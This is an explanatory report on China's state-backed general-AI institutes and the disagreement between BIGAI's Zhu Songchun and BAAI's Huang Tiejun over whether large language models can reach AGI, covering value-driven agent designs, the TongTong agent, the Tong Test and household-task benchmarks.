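# Chinese state-backed general AI institutes and scientist-advisers on how general AI arrives

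## The institutes, the scientists and the words they use

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. China's central and local governments support several institutes that work on it, and the institutes' heads disagree about how it will arrive. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), believes that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will never achieve AGI, according to The Guardian's *‘I have to do it’* (2025). In March 2026, in remarks to the state broadcaster CGTN published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he said that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise money, which he called the wrong direction. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), took the opposite view the same year.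 In an interview translated as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that researchers have found the route to AGI through today's large models, and that AGI already exists "to a certain extent". Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sees scientific discovery as the remaining test.

Beijing's city government classes both BIGAI and BAAI as "new-type R&D institutions". The city has ten, in fields such as quantum technology, brain science and AI. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), these institutions give researchers long-term support and more freedom to choose what to study and how to spend the money, and the city assesses the institutions against milestones over long cycles. This suits a director with an unfashionable idea, who would have to win over reviewers every few years under ordinary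 grant rules.

### BAAI and BIGAI

The two Beijing institutes are easy to mix up. Both are city-backed non-profits, a Peking University professor has a leading post at each, and their English names share most of their words. Their Chinese short names, Zhiyuan (智源) for BAAI and Tongyanyuan (通研院) for BIGAI, are easier to tell apart. BAAI is older and broader. It serves as a hub for universities and companies and also builds its own large models. BIGAI's only mission is AGI. A study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that BIGAI chose not to build the very large language models that OpenAI and Google champion.

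BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing, with the science minister and the mayor present, and Huang became its first dean (Deng, 2018, *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy*). The Beijing Municipal Government credits the launch to its own science commission and to Haidian District, home to Peking and Tsinghua universities. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, listed both universities among the members in 2019, along with Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan. By the city's count, BAAI helped to publish more than 1,470 papers in its first three years. Huanqiu also covered a 2019 speech in which Li Meng, then a vice-minister of science, said that "strong AI", an older name for much the same idea as AGI, was still rather distant.

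Huang now chairs BAAI, and Wang Zhongyuan is its president. Both men spoke at BAAI's conference in June 2026, and their titles come from reports of it. Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) gives Huang's, and Zheng's *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026) gives Wang's. LabIndex, an online directory of laboratories, still lists Zhang Hongjiang, formerly of Microsoft Research Asia, as founder and chairman. BAAI's staff total and budget do not seem to be public. Huang mentions only "relatively stable funding and teams".

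Huang headed Peking University's computer science department when BAAI opened, and he is still a professor there. He says that he once shared the natural scientist's instinct to understand the principles of intelligence before trying to build it, and that he had to free himself from that instinct.

In a 2025 interview, summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), he said that BAAI does what universities can't do and companies are reluctant to do. His case for having such an institute is mostly about timing. A professor can explore theory alone, he said in a fuller 2026 interview, but a working system needs a team, money and time, and the field may have moved on after a year of fundraising. Companies have the money but seldom bet much of it on an unproven approach, preferring to turn what others have tested into products. He argued that BAAI can choose a direction and build it,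 and that if it works, companies will follow with far larger sums.

The history of the technology Huang favours only partly fits this account. A company, Google, published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was still a non-profit when it used the design for the first GPT model in 2018. BIGAI may be the better example, since the big AI companies have mostly not pursued Zhu's approach.

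Zhu comes from a village near Ezhou, on the Yangtze, where his father ran a supply store. He took his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China in 1991 and a Harvard doctorate in 1996, and was a full professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, by 2006, according to Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu*. He made his name in computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images. In August 2020, after 28 years in the United States, he moved back to China. He told The Guardian that he had no Chinese job offer when he decided to leave, that he had two professorships by the autumn, and that the city of Beijing then agreed to sponsor an institute. But two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that his conversations with Beijing officials began in early 2018. An old friend from Harvard recalls Zhu saying before he left that China was giving him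 resources he could never get in America. Since 2023 Zhu has also been a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body whose members submit proposals.

Zhu founded BIGAI in September 2020, the date given in the institute's July 2026 brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) ("Towards general AI"). The brochure lists the city government and the ministries of science and education as supporters. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise describes BIGAI as a non-profit backed by the city and the science ministry. BIGAI is formally separate from the universities, but in practice the boundary is unclear. BIGAI's *About Us* calls it "affiliated with" Peking and Tsinghua. Zhu is also dean of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science, and since 2023 he has directed a state key laboratory that BIGAI and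 the university run together. In 2021 he set up special undergraduate classes at both universities, which feed students into the institute.

CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* mentions that BIGAI has premises with room for 1,000 staff and some 30 top scientists with degrees from leading American and British universities. The brochure gives neither a staff total nor a budget. The closest figure to a budget is in The Guardian, where two people close to Zhu said Chinese sources had offered him several hundred million dollars in research funding over five years. The offer was to Zhu, not necessarily to BIGAI, and it is unclear how much of the money he has received or spent.

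Some private money is also involved, and several pages of the brochure promote start-ups to investors. One start-up plans to make the world's first chip designed specially for AGI. Another, Imago, makes expressive robot faces, which it describes as infrastructure for bringing AGI into the real world, and is seeking 30 million yuan at a valuation of about 300 million. Zhu's complaint about AGI as a fundraising word therefore applies, to some extent, to start-ups in his own institute's brochure.

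### Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tsinghua

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020 at the World AI Conference, held annually in the city, and calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute". Its short profile for job-seekers describes its aims, from basic theory to uses in industry, health care and education, but not its funder, staff or budget. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, led the laboratory until his death in December 2023. Zhou Bowen took over in 2024. He had spent most of his career in industry, first at IBM Research and then running the AI business at the online retailer JD.com, before founding a start-up and becoming a professor at Tsinghua.

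Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, was founded in 2018 as a provincial laboratory of Guangdong. Its founding director is Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University known for his work on video coding. The laboratory runs a very large computing cluster and has trained large language models on it, so its practical work is closer to Huang's route than to Zhu's.

Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) differs in being part of a university. Zhang Yaqin founded it in 2020, according to Tsinghua AIR (2022), and was still its dean in Tsinghua AIR (2025). He was previously president of the search company Baidu and head of Microsoft Research Asia, according to his Tsinghua AIR biography. AIR aims to bring AI into industry and hires accordingly. In 2022 it reported that 78% of its core research team had front-line industrial experience, but it gave no staff total. It does not seem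 to publish a separate budget.

### How the models work

Zhu and Huang disagree about large models, one way of making AI. A large model is a neural network, a mathematical system loosely based on the brain's neurons, that has learned from very large amounts of data. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A large language model is a large model that works with text.

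Most of the learning comes from next-token prediction. A token is a small unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the text runs "she put the kettle on the" and the real next word is "stove". If the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.2, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly so that next time it would give a little more. Then it moves on to the next token, and repeats this trillions of times. Researchers also call the method autoregressive, because the model builds the probability of a whole text out of these single steps, each one depending on everything before it:

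P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Older methods gave each word one fixed meaning, an average over all its uses. The Transformer computes how each token relates to the others in the passage, so the same word can have different meanings in different sentences. Huang's example is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the eighteenth-century novel, in which a hint in one chapter may foreshadow an event dozens of chapters later. To predict such a book well, a model has to keep track of who the characters are and what has happened to them. Huang therefore rejects the description of next-token prediction as mere word statistics. The same method works on anything that can be divided into tokens, and BAAI has applied it to images, video and robot movements.

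Scaling means improving a model by adding data, parameters and computing power. As these three grow, the model's prediction error falls in fairly regular patterns, which researchers call scaling laws. Nobody in this dispute denies that, but Zhu and Huang disagree about whether improving prediction will eventually produce general AI or only better predictions.

Embodied AI perceives and acts through a robot or a simulated body. The camps differ less on it than their slogans suggest. BIGAI's best-known creation is TongTong, an animated little girl who does chores in a simulated home, and BAAI wants robots that can cope in any setting. In his June 2026 interview with Zhidongxi, Huang distinguished two ways of building the AI that controls a robot. Many companies join three models, for vision, language and action, which he thinks is reasonable for set jobs such as moving goods. BAAI wants to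 build a "world model", a single network that perceives, understands and predicts the results of actions, but he admits that this work is at an early stage. Others want to combine the two camps' approaches. Beijing scientists proposed as early as 2021 to supplement large static models with agents that learn by acting in real surroundings, according to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*.

### Two meanings of 通用人工智能

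The Chinese term for general AI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means "general", but in everyday Chinese it also describes things fit for many uses, such as standard parts, so the phrase can mean human-level AI or merely AI that does many jobs. For example, a hypothetical city plan could say 本市支持通用人工智能研发, "the city supports research and development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*". The city could be funding an attempt to match the human mind, which might take decades or fail, or adaptable software of a kind companies already sell, such as a language model that hospitals, schools and factories can all use.

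Some specialists think the Chinese term for general AI means the same as the English "AGI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, both of CSET, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the computer scientist Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. They had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines general AI as the point at which computers match or exceed human skill at most or all tasks.

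CSET, Hannas and Chang's own centre, has been less consistent in translating the term. Its *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), a translation of one of Zhu's speeches, has "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in its title, and its *China's Cognitive AI Research* uses "General Purpose AI" for the same Chinese words. That translation is almost certainly too weak for Zhu's use of the term. The BIGAI brochure gives AGI as the international name for the institute's subject, and the institute's logo builds the letters A, G and I into the character 通, the first in the Chinese term. Hannas and Chang are probably right about scientists who write about their own research goals. When a government plan uses the term without defining it, the meaning is harder to determine and has to be judged from the surrounding text.

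Even people who clearly mean AGI define it differently. Huang told his interviewer that if AGI requires self-awareness, nobody has built it yet, or at least the question is open. If it means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do, he thinks it is already here. A chatbot could meet that second definition and still fall far short of BIGAI's, which requires an agent that perceives, decides, learns, acts and works with others on its own initiative, in keeping with human feelings and ethics.

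## Zhu Songchun: general AI needs a designed mind, not a larger model

Zhu thinks of general AI as an agent that lives in an environment, notices what needs doing there and acts on its own values. He acknowledges that a program able to answer every question people ask could be very useful, but by his definition it would not be general AI, however large it grew. Most of his case against large language models follows from this definition.

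### Three marks of general AI

At the time of his January 2025 speech at Peking University, Zhu told a reporter that general AI must have three features, according to CSET's translation. It must be able to do unlimited tasks, whereas ordinary software does a set that its makers fixed in advance. It must find tasks for itself, which he described with the phrase 眼里有活儿, used of someone who sees dirty dishes and washes them without being asked. And its own values must drive its decisions, whereas he thinks data drives today's models. He gave the same list to Tencent Tech, Tencent's technology news service, in an interview at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

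The formal version is older. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, a paper that Zhu co-wrote and that first appeared in 2023, define a task T as a change from one set of situations to another:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the world, each fᵢ picks out one feature of it, and tᵢ is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, the starting set contains every situation in which the cup is empty, and the target set contains every situation in which it is full. Situations that differ only in something irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the curtains, count as the same. A feature can also be somebody's belief, which the team writes as a probability. Telling your grandmother where you put her glasses is therefore a social task, because it changes what she believes.

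Peng and colleagues argue that if 100 tasks aren't enough to make a system general, there is no reason 101 would be, and they conclude that general AI must handle infinitely many. But a robot arm that can put a cup anywhere on a table already does infinitely many tasks under the definition, because positions are continuous, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Zhu needs variety among the tasks, which is much harder to define. The team also accepts that nobody can run an infinite test, and proposes a finite sample of tasks, as in any other exam.

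Peng and colleagues illustrate the other two features with a household robot that comes across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside some spilt coffee, or a small child who asks it for sharp scissors. Programmers can't list every such case in advance, and a robot that wants the baby to be safe doesn't need them to.

Zhu's team uses "value" to mean something close to taste or principle. An agent might prefer tidy rooms to messy ones, or cooperation to competition, whatever its current task. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, "value" instead means the total reward the program can expect from a given situation onward. The 2023 paper's requirements also include an understanding of cause and effect and a body, real or simulated.

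### Why he thinks language isn't enough

In his 2025 book 为机器立心 (roughly, "Giving machines a heart"), Zhu called a large model a brain in a vat, according to Tencent Tech, because it can talk but nothing connects its words to the things they stand for. He told the interviewer that language models mainly learn statistical associations between words, and that people mistake their good performance for inner intelligence. A model may do well on a set of questions or manage a few software tools, but he expects those abilities to fail in open environments unless the model has a stable picture of the world, a grasp of causes, and its own goals.

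Zhu also said that each species has its own cognitive architecture, and that no amount of data or training will take an animal past the limits of that architecture. In his view, today's developers focus on parameters, data and computing power and neglect the architecture. He compared scaling to a student who obtains many exam papers in advance and never learns to think.

Zhu's comparison with animals assumes that the Transformer has limits like those that keep a goldfish from learning algebra, but he doesn't derive any such limit from the mathematics of the network. Huang's example of *Dream of the Red Chamber* also suggests that a training method doesn't determine what a network learns. Peng and colleagues do cite some experimental evidence for Zhu's view. When researchers gave language models the tests psychologists give to children, the models did poorly at understanding objects, other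 people's minds and especially causes. Those studies date from 2023 or earlier, and the models have changed a great deal since.

Zhu's argument about self-set tasks is stronger. An ordinary chatbot does nothing until someone prompts it. Companies now run the same models as agents that work for hours and find many subtasks themselves, but a person still assigns the overall job.

### Small data, big task

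Zhu calls his alternative "small data, big task". In the abstract for *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he says that he has argued for it since 2010 and that he and his colleagues pioneered the data-driven, statistical approach from the early 1990s. He is therefore partly turning against his own early work.

The classic statement of the idea is *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020). Its first author is Yixin Zhu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, and its last author is Zhu Songchun. The paper criticises AI researchers for using "big data for small tasks", meaning that they collected huge numbers of labelled examples to train a system for one narrow job.

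A picture used by Zhu Songchun and his colleagues shows a kitchen with a kettle, an upside-down ketchup bottle and a dog on a glass table. The usual way to make a computer interpret such a scene is to collect and label many thousands of photographs of kettles, train a network until it reliably outputs "kettle", and then do the same for ketchup bottles. This produces two good labels but no information about the water in the kettle, because no pixel shows it. The network may also fail to flag that the dog appears to be in mid-air, since the glass under it is nearly invisible.

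If the system started with some knowledge of how liquids behave and what people want, it could see someone tilting the kettle and work out that water will come out. The same knowledge of gravity would explain, without any photographs of ketchup, why somebody stood the ketchup bottle on its cap, which was to make the sauce run down. It would also tell the system that something must be holding up the dog. A few principles would therefore replace several large datasets. The system could go on to make tea by finding the kettle, gripping it, filling it and fetching the milk, and if the kettle were missing, it could look for something else that holds and heats water. The paper notes that a person does all this with a single visual system and can make a cup of coffee in under a minute.

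They group the missing knowledge under five headings: what things are for, how they behave physically, what people intend, what causes what, and what people prefer. They call this knowledge "dark" after dark matter, which physicists can't see but need to explain how stars move.

The slogan described the image classifiers of early 2020 well, but it didn't fit GPT-3, which OpenAI published weeks after the paper appeared. That single model, trained on big data, could do many tasks, including translation, question answering and simple arithmetic, after seeing a few examples of each. Zhu's point about efficiency is stronger, since people learn from far less text than a language model does. But the comparison depends on what counts as data, because a four-year-old has spent well over ten thousand waking hours watching the world.

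### How the agent would choose what to do next

Zhu's design for a mind has three parts, which he abbreviates to CUV. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises what the agent knows and how it decides. U stands for capability functions, or skills, such as seeing, speaking, moving and learning. V stands for value functions, which score some states of the world higher than others and so supply the agent's motives. In the ICLR abstract he describes general AI systems as points in a joint space of C, U and V. This scheme classifies agents but, unlike scaling laws, doesn't seem to predict how well any of them will perform.

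Peng and colleagues connect these parts in what they call the value-causality-behaviour chain. In their example, hunger, a value, gives a monkey the task of getting a banana. Gravity prevents it from jumping two metres to reach one, so it climbs the tree.

A household agent has to choose between several such tasks, and a little arithmetic shows how it might. The numbers and the adding-up rule here are invented. Say the agent has two values, safety with a weight of 0.6 and tidiness with a weight of 0.4. It walks into a kitchen where a cup stands on the very edge of the table and there are crumbs on the floor. For each possible task it estimates how much each value would improve, multiplies by the weights and adds up:

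- Moving the cup would improve safety by 0.5 and tidiness by 0.1, so it scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.
- Sweeping up would improve tidiness by 0.6 and safety not at all, so it scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The agent moves the cup and then sweeps, without being told to do either. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it would have swept first, because sweeping would score 0.48 and moving the cup 0.18. Changing the weights therefore changes the agent's character. Its choice also depends on its skills. If the agent with the original weights drops cups half the time, moving the cup is worth at most 0.17, and it should sweep or call an adult. The architecture has to make these parts work together, for instance by keeping the crumbs in memory while the agent deals with the cup.

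*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a similar prototype, an agent in a simulated home with 94 objects whose "persona" is a set of weights on seven values. The researchers adapted the values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, leaving out power, tradition and universalism because an agent living alone has nobody to dominate and no community. Language models run the system's modules, so a designed mind can contain large models. The practical dispute is whether the model should be the whole mind or a component.

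This example also makes it hard to say that such an agent's values are its own, because people chose the seven values. A chatbot gets its goals from a prompt and from its training, while a CUV agent gets them from value functions that its designers wrote or trained. The difference is real, because standing values work in situations that no prompt covers, but in both cases the goals come from people. Peng and colleagues allow that an agent could acquire its values implicitly, by learning from human preferences, and AI companies already use preference learning to shape how their chatbots behave. By the team's own account, then, a large model could in principle have values in Zhu's sense.

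Agents that set their own tasks could set bad ones. Zhu expects morality and social norms to emerge from the CUV framework and offers this as a way to make general AI safe. The 2023 paper is more cautious and calls for systems independent of the agent to restrain the tasks it generates and how it acts on them.

### TongTong

BIGAI built TongTong to show that the design works. In his March 2026 television interview, which Geopolitechs transcribed, Zhu described how the agent's world grew. It began as a desktop with some toys, then became a room where TongTong could walk, dance and turn somersaults, and later a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine. TongTong had parents and grandparents there, and eventually a little brother, Tian Tian. The team added a kindergarten about eighteen months before the interview. TongTong now lives in an "AI town", where one of its jobs was to go from person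 to person to find out who was responsible for a cat.

*TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the BIGAI simulator behind this kind of work. It has 115 indoor scenes, thousands of objects and a continuous town with schools, shops, hospitals and traffic. A lamp in the simulator won't light unless someone has connected the power and pressed the switch. BIGAI has published the source code, so other groups can use the simulator.

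TongTong appeared at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum in 2024, where it was named one of the ten most significant achievements (Beijing Municipal Government, *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'*, 2024). BIGAI released version 3.0 at the same forum on 29 March 2026. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (何, 2026), a report for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, gives Zhu's view that three years of development had brought breakthroughs in cognitive, social and spatial intelligence. 何 adds that the new version keeps its values consistent over a long conversation. Fan Lifeng, a researcher at the institute, said it can look for books and videos online and learn from them. Wu Yu, an engineer there, said people can follow its reasoning step by step, and that this prevents the made-up facts and contradictions common in large models. Being able to inspect the reasoning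 would help people find mistakes, but it wouldn't by itself stop the agent from making them.

The same report puts TongTong 3.0 at the mental level of a child of five or six. Global Times (2025) gave the same age for version 2.0 a year earlier, up from two or three at the 2024 debut. Zhu's ICLR abstract gives three or four. In a June 2026 speech published by China Science Daily, Zhu again said five or six and added that Beijing's 2025 government work report mentions the achievement. Tencent Tech reported more cautiously that, by the team's own assessment, some of TongTong's abilities have reached that level. Since versions 2.0 and 3.0 were given the same age, either version 3.0 improved in ways the age scale doesn't capture, or the scale is too rough to be of much use.

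Zhu told the television interviewer that TongTong is "really the first AGI agent". It isn't general AI in the usual sense, since a five-year-old can't do most of the mental work that adults do. Zhu seems to use the term for a kind of agent, whatever its level of ability. This makes his claim more reasonable, but harder to compare with what others mean by achieving AGI.

### Who tested what

The age comes from the Tong Test, which Zhu's team designed. In the 2023 version, an agent gets a level from one to five for each of five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and another for its values. To test values, the examiners might leave a cup near the edge of a table, give no instructions, and see whether the agent moves it. BIGAI's current site, *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, keeps these six dimensions and measures them against the stages of child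 development.

In a 2026 paper in a Chinese psychology journal, Peng Yujia, Zhu and colleagues at BIGAI and Peking University compared large models with young children. They assessed the children through 333 valid questionnaires, in which parents of three- to six-year-olds rated their child on 124 kinds of behaviour, such as warning an adult about a puddle. They then tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on eight household tasks in a simulated home. Each model attempted each task ten times, and researchers marked every attempt out of ten by hand. Six-year-olds averaged over 50 out of 100 on every task. Some models did about as well at packing a suitcase, but all of them did worse on the other tasks, scoring around 30 on several and lower still on building blocks, jigsaws and cleaning a room.

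The study assessed children and models differently. The children's scores rest mainly on their parents' opinions, which the BIGAI team acknowledges as a limitation, while the models had to do the tasks through software that turned their words into movements. The team also removed tasks it thought too easy for machines, such as counting to ten, along with direct tests of memory and calculation. This is defensible, because a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without being intelligent. But removing the tasks machines are good at and converting the remaining scores into an age will produce a low age.

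The *TongSIM* paper reports a larger trial with 17 models and eight tasks that have much the same names. The best overall score was 24.53 out of 100, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best score on each task, as Sun and colleagues report them, varied enormously:

| Task | Best score out of 100 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing gifts | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting tables | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
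| Tidying rooms | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building blocks | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 |
| Preparing baggage | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Understanding buttons | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 |

These numbers don't fit well with those in the psychology paper, where some of the four models scored above 50 on the suitcase task. In *TongSIM*, GPT-4o scored 8.18 on preparing baggage and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6. On understanding buttons, scores were around 30 in the psychology paper and 5 or less in *TongSIM*. The details of the tasks may differ, but so did the connection between model and simulator. The team built extra modules for perception and movement for the psychology paper, and relied on prompts alone for *TongSIM*. The scores probably depend a good deal on that connection, so it would be rash to infer a model's mental age from them. All of these models are also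 well behind the best of late 2026.

Neither paper gives a score for TongTong. The psychology paper, which Zhu co-wrote, says that no agent yet has all the abilities of the "general" stage, which corresponds to a child from birth to six. In the paper's roadmap, agents acquire these abilities first, then specialised skills, and only then work in industry. Yet Zhu said in his June speech that agents built around TongTong's technology already work in more than 20 fields, including education and care for the elderly.

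No outside group seems to have published a test of TongTong. On 27 May 2026, Beijing's market regulator issued a local standard for testing the visual abilities of general AI in homes, which BIGAI lists in its *Latest Updates*. The standard describes how to run a test but doesn't certify that any agent has passed. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, thinks standard environments and tests for unfinished AGI systems are useful, so long as nobody mistakes them for "definitive measurement devices". He said general intelligence isn't precisely defined the way temperature is.

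### The race as a story for investors and governments

Zhu also objects to the pursuit of ever larger models on economic and political grounds. In January 2025 he said, in CSET's translation, that America's account of AI presents big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome. He argued that this account is partly self-fulfilling, because foreign companies lose confidence and invest less, while capital flows to the United States, funds more research there and widens the gap.

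By July 2026, BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, had extended his argument to explain the whole AI boom. He told the World AI Conference that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington were playing as a trio. In his account, the race to AGI gives technology companies the funding, investors the growth story and the government the strategic goal they need. He thinks the US government tolerates the bubble because the country will keep the data centres, power supplies and talent after it bursts, as it kept the fibre-optic cables after the dot-com crash.

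Zhu named three ideas he considers mistaken and thinks marketing has turned into tools for raising money: that large models are already AGI or nearly so, that scaling will produce AGI, and that AI may wipe out humanity. On the third, he argued that companies make their products sound powerful by calling them dangerous, which keeps their valuations high. He added that safety and regulation do matter.

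He also criticised China, saying that important Chinese AI conferences had spread the American story by inviting American experts to repeat it. He told Tencent Tech that buying chips and building computing centres without a real use for them could waste resources, though he agreed that China needs its own hardware. He defined a bubble as investors paying too much, too early, for the future value of an immature technology, but accepted that bubbles also build infrastructure and attract talented people.

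Much of this is plausible. Companies that need billions of dollars have a reason to promise a great deal. The claim about Washington's intentions is weaker, because Zhu infers a plan from the fact that America would benefit. The comparison with fibre-optic cables is also weak, since AI chips go out of date much faster.

More importantly, none of it shows whether large models can become general AI. The internet changed the world even though the dot-com bubble burst, and scaling could fail even if every investor had behaved sensibly. When his interviewer asked, Zhu said that whether large models are commercially useful and whether they lead to AGI are "of course" different matters. But in the conference speech he said that the turmoil in technology shares had confirmed his judgement of January 2025, when he had questioned the big-model route as well as the American story. Falling share prices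 are evidence about expected profits, but they provide very little evidence about what a neural network can learn.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built a strong language model cheaply, illustrates the difference. A 2025 feature in *Science*, which BIGAI reprints on its website, presents the company's success as welcome news for Zhu. That success helped his argument about the story, because it suggested that the barriers were lower than many people had supposed, but it didn't support his technical argument, since DeepSeek's model is also a large language model.

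In the same speech, Zhu said he wants China to have its own story about AGI, so he does not object to such stories in general. His institute, which depends on public money, would have a leading role in that story.

### The missing comparison

Anyone can test a large model, and thousands of people have. No system built on Zhu's plan seems to have matched the leading models on a test given to both. Tencent Tech made a similar point about commercial results, and wondered whether his approach was far-sighted or an unproven academic bet.

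Zhu thinks the usual tests measure the wrong thing. They score correct answers to set questions, but he thinks general intelligence shows when nobody has set a question. His BIGAI colleagues add that developers tune their models to climb the rankings, and they criticize multi-task test platforms, including BAAI's FlagEval, for covering neither tasks a system sets itself nor values. The two Beijing institutes therefore disagree about how to test for general AI as well as how to build it.

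Zhu is right that a high score on exam questions wouldn't show that a machine can run a household. But his own side's published results don't show that either, because in both household trials the researchers told the models what to do. The models' failures at jigsaws and tidying are some evidence about their grasp of space and movement, but they don't show whether the models would have noticed the cup on the edge of the table. Tencent Tech reports Zhu's view that social intelligence is the last barrier to AGI and that every large model fails at it completely. The models don't do so badly, though, where the *TongSIM* paper looks at social understanding. Sun and colleagues had models work out seating plans for groups of characters with likes, dislikes and feuds, and GPT-5 satisfied 56.9% of the social preferences and 86.1% of those about conflicts.

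A better experiment would be easy to design. It would place TongTong and several current models in homes that none of them has seen, with the same controls and no instructions, and outsiders would judge what they do. If TongTong won, that would be the best evidence yet for Zhu's approach. Without such an experiment, Zhu can dismiss any unfavorable result by saying the tests are wrong.

Zhu doesn't seem to have given a date for general AI. According to Tencent Tech, in early 2024 he compared large models to climbing Everest and general AI to reaching the moon. This suggests he thinks larger models won't lead to general AI, but it doesn't indicate how long general AI will take. A 2030 forecast appears in an AI-generated summary of Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), but the summary doesn't attribute it to Zhu. The Caixin commentary promotes the CUV framework and a Shanghai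 start-up incubator that BIGAI co-founded.

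## Huang Tiejun and the Beijing Academy: the route has been found

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, thinks the hard part of reaching general AI was finding a route, and that researchers have found it. In his 2026 interview with The Intellectual, which Geopolitechs published in English, he dated the discovery to 2018, the year of OpenAI's first GPT model. He calls next-token prediction with the Transformer the only universal path because he thinks it can handle every kind of data. He sees the remaining work as engineering on a larger scale.

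Huang uses "general AI" to mean broad competence, which he thinks today's models already have to some extent. He argued that they outperform many people and can pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Zhu Songchun's definition would exclude these models because they have no values of their own and don't set their own tasks.

Huang treats self-awareness as a separate question, and says that the people who proposed the term AGI in the 1990s assumed such systems would have it. That history is doubtful, because the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used the term in a 1997 paper, wrote that such systems did not have to be conscious. In June 2026 Huang told Zhidongxi that AI is not yet conscious in the narrow human sense, but that some of its behaviour resembles a conscious response.

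### Intelligence as prediction

Huang starts from the claim that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. An animal relies on experience to decide whether to flee, and people study old economic figures to guess where the economy is going. In his account, biological intelligence evolved by making correct choices more likely. He thinks training a network to predict the next token has a similar effect on it.

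He then borrows two ideas from biology. The first is that structure determines function, as DNA determines an organism's form, and he gives the Transformer this role in AI. The second is that the environment gradually reshapes structure, and in AI he gives that role to data. He says that before 2018, by contrast, people mainly designed the intelligence themselves by writing rules and building knowledge bases. This contrast is too simple, because neural networks were learning to recognise images from data several years before that.

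The argument has two gaps. First, an animal may predict that a lion will charge, but it runs because it wants to live, and prediction alone doesn't produce that desire. AI companies and BAAI partly fill this gap with later training that rewards some answers over others. Second, the comparison with evolution is loose, because evolution changes how a brain is built, while training adjusts the numbers inside a Transformer without changing its layout. Zhu thinks the limits come from the layout.

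### Aeroplanes before aerodynamics

Huang calls it bookish to argue, as some researchers do, that nobody should call large models intelligent until somebody can explain how they work. The Wright brothers flew, he said, when aerodynamics was far from mature, and the theory came later. He sees some use for theory but doesn't think it should be a precondition, and he warned that people who waited for a complete theory might not build AI in 300 years. He made the same complaint about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that DeepSeek's model showed no new scientific progress. In Huang's view, Hassabis was judging an invention as if it were a discovery. Huang had already drawn this distinction in his 2025 interview. According to Peking University, he said then that science needs the inspiration of genius, while technology needs material support and repeated trial and error.

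The history mostly supports him. The Wrights had little theory, but they had measurements, including tests of some 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. They also had an easy way to know when they had succeeded, which general AI lacks. Huang says that any finite test shows only a small part of intelligence and that the tests must change as AI improves. If so, high scores can't settle whether general AI already exists.

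A more precise objection is that a model can do well on tests without understanding anything outside them. *The Singleton Fallacy*, a 2021 paper that defends language models against some of their critics, describes their understanding as entirely structural, meaning that they learn only how symbols combine and replace one another. Huang accepts that a machine without a body can learn meaning only through relationships among symbols. But he thinks those relationships are enough for a model to understand a long novel better than most of its readers do. In his view, refusing to call this intelligence because it fits no theory is as absurd as denying that aeroplanes fly.

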